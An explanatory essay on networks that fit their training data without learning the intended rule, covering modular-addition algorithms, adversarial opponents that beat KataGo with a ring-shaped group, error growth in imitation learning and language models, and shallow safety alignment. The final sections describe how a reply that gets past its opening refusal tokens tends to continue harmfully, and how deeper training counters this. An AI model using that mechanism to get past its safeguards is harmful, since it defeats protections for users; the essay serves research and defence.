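Transformers trained on the same task can learn other methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard one used the method that Nanda's group had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Another, trained with constant attention (the part of a transformer that decides how much each input contributes), used a method called the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

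An ordinary clock face shows how averaging can work. The pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 3 and 3 all add up to 6, and their midpoints all lie on the line from the centre through 3. A network can therefore work out the sum from the line on which the midpoint falls. The method fails for opposite numbers. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, but both midpoints are at the centre. With a modulus of 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. For the inputs a and b, the Pizza's score for an answer c is

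|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is 2π/59 times the frequency. The first factor is close to zero for nearly opposite numbers, and the Clock's score lacks it. This formula explained about 99% of the variance in the second network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock's formula. Using one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and using three it got 91.4%. Different circles put different pairs opposite each other, so each can make up for some of the others' weaknesses.

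*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also reports networks that use the Pizza algorithm. Looking for one expected algorithm inside a network is therefore too strict a test of whether it has learned the rule. The test should be whether the computation gives the right answer for every input, and a combination of methods that each fail on some inputs can still do this.

### What separates the tasks

Modular addition has few useful cues. Knowing only one of the two numbers doesn't help predict the sum, so a network has to combine both. In the logic problems, when a problem has many rules, counting them gives a good guess at the answer, and a network that combines several such cues can reach a low loss without chaining facts. The remaining errors still push training somewhat towards chaining facts, but much less than if the cues were useless.

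Nanda's network was also trained on 30% of a small, closed set of problems, for 40,000 passes with strong weight decay. Zhang's network was trained on a tiny part of an enormous set for 20 passes. We can't tell from these two studies how much of the contrast comes from the tasks and how much from the training. One could separate them by training on the logic problems for much longer and varying the weight decay. If accuracy on differently sampled problems then rose late in training, the original training would have been too short. If accuracy stayed low, the cues would be a better explanation.

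The networks in the orbit and skull experiments fitted their data extremely well, but the researchers were looking for structure that the training loss didn't require. Gradient descent may still find such structure if it makes the data easier to fit or reduces a penalty. Otherwise, a network with that structure is one of many that fit the data, as in D'Amour's underspecified models.

### Larger models

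Larger models show both kinds of behaviour. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add up three kinds of stationery and then three kinds of animals, using the same numbers. It got the stationery right in all three trials and the animals wrong in all three. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen items in a list of numbers but not chosen words in a sentence, and it could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. These results are only illustrations, because there were too few trials to measure how often the models fail, and newer models may well pass the same tests.

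Kumar's group point out that GPT-4 may have improved because it developed a single procedure for adding things, or because it saw enough examples to cover more cases separately. They don't claim to know which. But if failures count as evidence for fractured representations and successes don't count against them, nothing a model does could refute the hypothesis. Tests like Zhang's and Vafa's are more useful here because the researchers specify in advance what a model that has learned the rule should be able to do.

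Evidence from inside large models is also easy to misread. Kumar and colleagues mention an analysis in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough estimate. A rough estimate can be part of an exact method, even though it sounds like a substitute for addition. If a network computes the last digit of a sum and an estimate within 4 of the right answer, only one number fits both.

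Freeborn takes a middle position, arguing that deep learning systems often understand parts of their subject, but usually through separate pieces of understanding that work locally rather than a few general principles. This would explain why the same system can succeed at a hard problem and fail at an easy one. His account also fits Zhang's rules-first network, which handled short chains of reasoning in both samples but failed on long ones in the unfamiliar sample.

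### Whether the internals matter

If a network gives the right output on every input, its internal workings don't matter for the task itself. Someone who only wants sums modulo 59 has no reason to prefer the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm if both always give the right answer.

Kumar and colleagues reply that a network's internals affect what it can learn next. If a network represents the symmetry of a face only once, a change to one side carries over to the other, whereas a network that represents each side separately has to learn every change twice. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the related point that two representations can match on all observed data and still lead to different predictions about what happens when someone intervenes. The skull experiment supports the reply from Kumar's group only indirectly, since they changed weights by hand and did not test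 whether the Picbreeder network learns new pictures faster. Vafa's group did study learning, and in their Othello experiments, networks whose predictions depended more on the true board also did better on new tasks about it.

The objection also assumes that we know the outputs are right. Researchers can check all 12,769 pairs for modular addition, but not every logic problem or every possible photograph. An opponent can search for the cases they missed, as happened with Go programs that had beaten the best human players. Knowing how a network computes its answers is then one of the few ways to learn how it will handle inputs that nobody has tried.

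## A failure of superhuman Go programs

Go is a board game with a few exact rules, and the best programs play it far better than any person. An attacker can change the board only by making legal moves, so they can't alter the input invisibly as they could with a photograph. In 2022, researchers still found a way to beat the strongest publicly available program, using a plan that a good amateur can learn.

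### Groups and liberties

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19 by 19 grid, and stones don't move once placed. Course slides from MIT (2019) define a connected group as stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines, but not diagonally, and a group's liberties as the empty intersections next to it. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

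A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Two neighbouring groups without this protection often end up in a race, in which each player tries to be the first to fill the other group's liberties, the empty points next to it. To judge the race, a player has to count each group's liberties. The rule is to count every liberty once, and it is the same for a group of any shape.

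### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is an open-source program created by David Wu. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program combines this network with a search. Each step of the search, called a visit, follows a promising sequence of moves to a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. The network's move probabilities also influence which sequences the search follows.

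KataGo learns from games against itself. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates of the chance of winning closer to the actual results. A better network improves the search, which provides better examples. The training distribution therefore consists mostly of positions that arise when KataGo plays both sides.

### Training an opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights or gradients. Their method resembled KataGo's own training, with two changes. The opponent played against KataGo instead of itself, learning only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The opponent started with random weights and first played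 weak early versions of KataGo, then stronger versions with more search.

The first opponent tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only against KataGo with little or no search. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and repeated the training. The second opponent found a different plan, which also worked against KataGo without the new restriction:

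| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rates are rough because they come from only 50 games each. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

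The opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, but it also beats a program that beats professionals, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in that program.

### The ring-shaped group

The winning plan goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker builds a small group inside an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring.
3. The attacker loosely surrounds the ring from the outside, so that it can't connect to KataGo's other stones.
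4. The attacker fills the ring's liberties one at a time. KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save the ring.

More search helps, as the table shows, but it relies on the same network. If the network rates the ring as safe and gives the saving moves a low probability, the search rarely tries them. It finds the danger only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. Later versions of the attack seem to exploit this. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, one opponent gave its outer groups plenty of liberties, so KataGo may have to look further ahead to find the danger.

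### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also ran the opponent against two other superhuman programs, without further training. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies. These rates are low, but a weak player should almost never win such games. In the discussion under the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-rated human would rank among the best 250 in the world.

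People can carry out the plan without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it from the opponent's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the plan against the programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

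Pelrine's success shows that the weakness is general enough for a person to understand and exploit in new games, so the opponent hadn't merely found a particular sequence of moves that KataGo answers badly. Separately trained programs have the same weakness, so chance details of one training run can't be the main cause.

### Why the ring matters

Wu offered an explanation in a comment on the same essay. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer a point received information only from its immediate neighbours. To count a large group's liberties, the network had to pass partial counts from stone to stone through many layers. In a line of stones, each stone can add its own liberties to the count from the left and pass on the total, then do the same with the count from the right. The counts stop at the ends of the line, so the network counts each liberty once. The same method works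 if the group branches.

In a ring of stones, the counts never reach an end where they would stop. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has 6 liberties, each next to only one stone. After 40 layers, the counts have gone around the ring twice in each direction, giving 12 liberties from the left and 12 from the right. The network therefore gets a total of at least 24 and rates a group in serious danger as safe. A correct method would have to record which liberties it had already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity.

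Learning the harder method would reduce KataGo's average training loss very little. Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. When KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning and then loses, the cross-entropy loss for that estimate is about 4.6. Even if every estimate in those games were this bad, they would add less than 0.005 to the average loss.

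Wu tested whether the ring mattered by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or between the ring and the inner group. This is good evidence that the closed loop causes the error, because the edits left in place the other features that might have explained it. It is weaker evidence for double counting, since any method that fails on loops would give the same result. Wu was only somewhat more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

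Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in only one of them. The signals were similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. So the network responds to the ring at layer 26, but nobody has yet worked out what it calculates there.

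Cohen, in *The weakness of AI Go programs*, proposes a different cause. After working out a local fight, a person can revise their judgement of the whole board, but KataGo's search can't revise its network's judgement in this way during a game. This helps to explain why KataGo doesn't recover from its error. It doesn't explain why the network makes the error with rings but not with similar groups that don't close. The two explanations are compatible.

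### What the network failed to learn

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and another of Wang's co-authors, saw the result as a sign of a general flaw. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* reports his view that deep-learning systems are limited by what they are trained on. Marcus agrees in *David beats Go-liath*, saying that even immense amounts of training data don't guarantee that such a system will generalize to new situations.

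Taken literally, Russell's view is too strong, because almost every position in the middle of a Go game is new, and KataGo usually handles these positions better than any person. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* makes a narrower claim. Liberties and safe groups are among the most basic concepts in Go, and the essay's author had been certain that the programs had learned them. KataGo seems to have learned something very similar instead, which gave the right answers in nearly all of its training games but not for large rings.

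### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began defending KataGo by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting networks and tried two further defences.

For one of these, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo until it could beat the latest opponent, playing 18% of its games against that opponent and the rest against itself. Then they trained the opponent until it could win again or reached a limit on computation.

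For the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which information can pass directly between distant points on the board, and trained it from scratch through games against itself. It was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search, but with 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans.

The table shows how the original ring attack and newly trained opponents did against each defence.

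| Program under attack | Opponent | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions | Original | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with ring positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with ring positions | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
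| KataGo, May 2024, with further positions | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Retrained | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, from an early version | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, from an early version | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

All the successful opponents in the table used some form of the ring. Another opponent won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits with an unrelated trick. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, as if it could recapture. The rule against repeating an earlier position blocked the recapture, and a group that KataGo should have captured survived. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids.

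The transformer's losses count against the part of Wu's explanation that blames convolution, though Wu had said beforehand that he did not know whether a transformer would do better. A transformer does not have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour, yet it has the same weakness. It could still have learned a faulty way of counting, since the correct way was just as rarely useful in its training games. Tseng and colleagues also cite a network that combines convolution with a transformer, which was more robust on ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

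The suspected cause of this failure is training through self-play. If a network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, both sides in its practice games share the mistake. The attacking side then has no reason to surround the ring, and the ring's survival seems to confirm that it was safe. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training has evidently not reached one.

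### Whether the ring positions lie off the manifold

The geometric explanation of adversarial examples does not transfer easily to Go. Each point on the board is empty or holds a black or white stone, so real positions don't form a smooth surface that a tiny change could step off. Changing one stone can also change who should win, so a small change to a position can matter in a way that a small change to a pixel does not.

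The ring positions, too, can arise naturally. They are legal, KataGo's own moves help create them, and Wu says a notable example appears in top professional games every few years. They are better described as a rare part of the training distribution than as points outside it. The case therefore supports the claim that a network can reach a low average loss without learning the intended rule, but it is little evidence for the manifold explanation. Similarly, the language model that Zhang's group trained on logic problems failed when the proportions of different problems changed, even though every problem could have appeared in training.

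### More data as the cure

If rings are too rare in self-play, adding more of them should solve the problem. Wu's early results supported this. Two months after he added the ring positions, KataGo's estimates had changed greatly in many of them and were still improving. By May 2023, the original opponent no longer won any of its 50 games at 32 visits. Training against any one fixed attack seems easy and effective.

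But the defence did not extend to slightly different rings. The successful variants differ mainly in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it. These differences are subtle to people and don't make defending any harder for them. After the nine rounds, a new opponent needed less than 5% of the defended program's computation to win 81% of games at 512 visits. If the added positions had taught KataGo to judge rings correctly in general, retraining the opponent should not have restored its success so easily.

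KataGo kept what it had learned about old rings but did not apply it to new ones. In Tseng's experiment, each defended version could usually beat all the earlier opponents when it had at least 16 visits. One commenter on the essay had instead predicted that KataGo would learn to avoid rings in one corner, lose to rings in another, and forget the first lesson while learning the second.

The extra training still made attacks harder. Undefended KataGo lost 82% of games even at a million visits, while the defended versions in the table lost 27% to 56% at 65,536 visits. People also found some of the newer attacks more difficult to carry out. Pelrine failed more than 20 times before he beat the December 2023 network with one variant at 512 visits. But with a variant that used a larger ring, he won at 4,096 visits on his third try.

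These experiments therefore don't rule out that enough data would work. Nine rounds cover few of the possible rings, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues think that finding varied attacks with less computation might eventually lead to a full defence. They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against a population of different strategies, so that the ring attack might come up during training. Both proposals rely on variety, since adding more examples of known rings has mostly improved KataGo's play against those rings.

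## Imitated behaviour that unfolds over many steps

KataGo at least trained on positions from its own play, whereas a program that copies an expert trains on situations that the expert's actions produced. When the program runs alone, its own actions determine what comes next, so one small error can lead it into a situation that no example covers.

### A driver who never leaves the lane

Suppose engineers record an expert driver's view of the road (the state) and steering (the action) at each moment. They then train a network to predict the action from the state, as they would train an image classifier. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, and the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy. The training loss is an average over the states that the expert visited, so if the expert always stays in the middle of the lane, no example shows how to get back there.

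Let x be the car's distance from the middle in centimetres. Each step adds the steering u to x, and the learner's policy is u = −kx. In every example x and u are both 0, so every value of k fits perfectly, and gradient descent leaves k at its starting value, just as it left the weights from Marcus's constant digit unchanged. If k starts at 0.5, the car halves its distance from the middle at each step, but if k starts at −0.05, the distance grows by 5% per step, and 1 centimetre becomes 131 centimetres after 100 steps.

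Real drivers drift a little and correct themselves, so their recordings contain some information about k, but it may not be enough. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a linear controller to copy a person's steering in Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. Recording more laps didn't reduce the number of times the kart fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike. They also trained a controller to copy a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the controller often got stuck next to one.

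### How the errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average chance per step that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in the expert's states. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the argument goes like this:

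1. Until the learner first departs from the expert, it visits the same states. If εₜ is its chance of differing at step t in the expert's states, the chance that the first departure comes at step t is at most εₜ.
2. After that, the training error gives no information about what the learner does. In the worst case, each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onwards costs 1.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most the sum of εₜ(T − t + 1) over all steps. The εₜ add up to Tε and no multiplier exceeds T, so the total is at most T²ε.

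With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 10, compared with Tε = 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later steps. The extra cost reaches 10 if all the risk falls on the first step, which then has a 10% chance of a mistake that ruins all 100 steps. If the risk is the same at every step, the extra cost is at most about 5.

Quadratic growth doesn't require unfamiliar states. Suppose a program has to repeat a binary digit 100 times, reading its own last output each time, and flips the digit by mistake once in a thousand steps. A wrong digit then stays wrong until the next flip. The expected number of wrong digits is

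T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2,

a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from earlier work on predicting sequences. Here it gives 4.7, although the program copies its last output equally reliably throughout. The errors add up because nothing corrects them.

### Asking the expert about the learner's states

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

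1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and store the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the engineers keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

The improved guarantee depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from starting with the expert in control of the whole run and handing the learner one more step at a time, beginning with the first. Each extra step changes the cost only if the learner's action differs from the expert's, and then by at most u. The total extra cost is therefore at most uTε, where ε now measures the error in the learner's own states. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the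 bound is 0.5 if a mistake adds at most 5 to the cost. If a mistake sends the car over a cliff, u is 100 and DAgger's bound is 10, which is no better than before.

The new ε may also be larger than the old one, because a single policy must now fit more varied states. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies does almost as well on the states it visits as the best single policy does on all the collected data. Their proof assumes a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point), which deep networks generally don't have.

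In the kart game, with about 1,000 new examples per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen. The benefit was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program read a word letter by letter and used its previous answer as a clue. It got 82% of letters right without the clue, 83.6% after training with correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. The previous answer was only a small part of the input, so a wrong one had a limited effect.

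### Newer results on length

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed that the penalty for length can disappear without any further questions to the expert. To see why in a simplified case, suppose the expert's actions are discrete, like the moves in a board game. The learner chooses among a million candidate policies, including the expert's own, and picks one that matches all 10,000 demonstrations. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in more than 0.2% of runs has at most a 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing this test, or about two in a billion. With a million candidates, the chance that any such policy passes is at most about 0.2%. So the chosen policy almost certainly matches the expert from start to finish in at least 99.8% of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

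If a failed run has a total cost of at most 1, the expected extra cost is at most 0.002. This is consistent with the T²ε bound, which keeps ε fixed as T grows. The newer analysis instead fixes the number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more examples, so the error per step can fall as T rises. The actual theorem uses the log-loss, the cross-entropy that trains classifiers, applied to whole runs. It assumes that the total cost of a run is limited and that the class of policies doesn't become harder to learn as runs get longer.

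The argument relies on exact matches, which are practically impossible if the action is a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n with n examples and still never choose exactly the right value. All of its actions then count as wrong, so ε is 1, and for a run of 100 steps T²ε is 10,000, even though the total loss can be at most 100.

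They proved that error can grow exponentially in such tasks, even when the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially. For some families of smooth tasks, a learner can achieve a training error of order εₙ with n demonstrations, but the error when the policy runs is, for at least one task in the family, at least a constant times

min( 1.05^H · εₙ, 1/(ML²) ).

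H is the number of steps, L limits how steeply the policy changes, and M limits how sharply it bends. The first term multiplies the training error by 131 for 100 steps and by about 17,000 for 200, until the second term caps it.

A learner's steering can make errors grow even in a system that is stable without it. Suppose a car's distance x from the middle halves by itself at every step, but the learner doesn't know which way round the steering is wired. The expert knows, and steers by −0.55x or +0.55x accordingly, which leaves −0.05x. With the wrong sign, the distance becomes 0.5x + 0.55x = 1.05x and grows by 5% per step. Not steering would be safe in this example. In the tasks that Simchowitz's group constructed, however, the learner has to steer to match the demonstrations, and no smooth policy can do this while staying stable under both possible systems.

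| Result | Actions | Main assumption | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Discrete | Fixed error rate in the expert's states | Up to T²ε |
| Ross and colleagues (DAgger) | Discrete or continuous | Expert labels the learner's states | Up to uTε |
| Foster, Block and Misra | Discrete | Log-loss, limited total cost per run | Need not grow with length |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous | Smooth policy, unknown system, no further help | At least 1.05^H times training error in the worst case, up to a cap |

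The exponential result applies to the worst task in a family, so it doesn't imply that every robot trained by imitation will fail. It also covers only policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state, and have the same random noise, if any, in every state. In simulations on one of the difficult systems, a diffusion policy, which can vary its randomness with the state, did better than ordinary behaviour cloning. Executing actions in groups of four or eight, without observing the state in between, helped further. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary behaviour cloning works if the expert's states are spread out enough. This fits the driving example, where a driver's wobbles provide the missing information. But if the system may be unstable, exponential growth in error is unavoidable for any method that learns only from demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory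 Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore proposes changing how robots execute actions and how engineers collect data, rather than the learning procedure.

### Language models reading their own output

A language model predicts a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During its basic training, it reads text that people wrote. In use, it chooses a token, adds it to the text and reads the result, so it too has to act in states that its own choices produce. The result from Foster's group is more relevant here than the one about steering because a language model's actions are discrete and its loss is the log-loss. But a model never matches human text exactly.

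The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that long outputs must fail. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, n tokens are all correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the calculation holds only if errors are independent, which is doubtful when a model can look back over its own output. In practice, when a model is asked the same question several times, its most common answer is often more accurate than a single one, whereas if errors simply compounded, the repeated attempts should give several failures.

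The argument also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly assumes that adding tokens never brings an output closer to the correct one. That assumption is reasonable if the output has to match word for word, but much less so if only the meaning matters, because a model can write that an earlier figure was wrong and give the right one.

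Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors lead to further errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

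A wrong total carries over to later turns, so the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were almost perfectly accurate when given a long, correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

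Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were the exception. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and removing the history also helped models that didn't reason first. Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to give correct answers rather than the most likely continuation of the text. Sinha and colleagues also found that earlier errors led to further errors in more realistic tasks, such as online shopping.

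Other studies found that errors accumulate within a single long answer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted an error rate that grows by a factor of 1.003 to 1.10 with each added step, whereas independent errors would give a factor of 1. At 1.01, the rate is about 2.7 times as high for an output of 100 steps. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) attribute errors in arithmetic and similar tasks to small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism that add up until they cross a threshold. Their two-parameter formula fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 very well in most cases. R1 reasons before answering, so reasoning doesn't remove every kind of accumulation.

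Sinha's group measured how many numbers models from 2025 could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even large models managed no more than six, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with it. Errors do accumulate in language models, but how fast they do so depends so much on the model and how it works through the task that a fixed error rate e is a poor basis for predicting failure.

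### Safety training and the start of a reply

Developers train language models further so that they refuse harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured which parts of a reply this training affects. At each position they compared the probabilities p that the safety-trained model gave to possible next tokens with the probabilities q from the original model, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

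Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over all tokens v.

The divergence is 0 if the two models agree completely. For Llama-2 and Gemma, two openly available models, it was much larger over the first few tokens of harmful replies than over later tokens.

Changing the first few tokens of a model's replies is often enough to pass a safety test. The original Llama-2 model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When researchers started its replies with one of five refusal phrases, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. But if a safety-trained model's reply gets past its opening without a refusal, the model is far more likely to continue harmfully.

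The cause resembles the gap in the driving data, since people who write example replies don't begin to help with a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own replies, could supply such cases much as DAgger does. But a model that nearly always begins with a refusal rarely produces a bad beginning to learn from. Training on a learner's own states protects it only in states it tends to reach, so it helps little if someone else steers the learner elsewhere.

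*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the effect to the gradients. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the original model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02 but gives each later token 0.95 once a refusal has begun, the gradient is 0.98 at the first token and only 0.05 at the later ones. Training hardly changes the model's predictions for the later tokens because it can already continue a refusal.

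If missing recoveries are the problem, adding them should help. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. The effect of training reached deeper into the reply, and the model often resisted common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead changed the training procedure, and reports that the new procedure suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between positions 20 and 100. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, also reports a change that lasts throughout the reply. But a large divergence doesn't show that the change made the model safer, so the measure of unsafe tokens is better evidence of protection.

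*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but it cites Qi's 2024 result as support. Its own method concentrates the change around a point where the model assesses the request and commits to a decision, and the divergence fades afterwards. The depth of the change evidently depends on the training method, and the 2024 measurements don't show how deep it is in the newest commercial models.

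### What a data manifold could mean for text

Like the stones in Go, tokens can't change by a tiny amount, so the manifold explanation doesn't apply directly to text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 100 tokens has about five million neighbours that differ from it in one token. Nobody would write most of these, but a reader can usually see the change.

The model's first step turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings sit in a continuous space, so one could look for a surface on which they lie. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) argues that they don't form a manifold. If so, "on-manifold" and "off-manifold" have no clear meaning for embeddings, although the terms might still be useful for the model's later internal states.

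One could also measure distance by what a text means or does. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* allows the distance between two programs to be the number of failed tests, and the distance between two pieces of prose to reflect their meaning. Two texts can then be close even if they share few words. This measure is nearer to the idea of a change that doesn't matter to people, but it doesn't provide directions along a surface or away from it.

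For behaviour over many steps, probability is a more useful guide than geometry. The counterpart of the manifold is the set of contexts that are reasonably likely under the training distribution, and a model can leave this set through its own mistakes, as the car leaves its lane. But a model can also fail after a mistake when it does have relevant examples. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models make more errors after seeing errors because they continue the text in the most likely way. A list with many wrong totals probably continues with more wrong totals, so the model may be predicting the text well while failing at the addition its user wanted.
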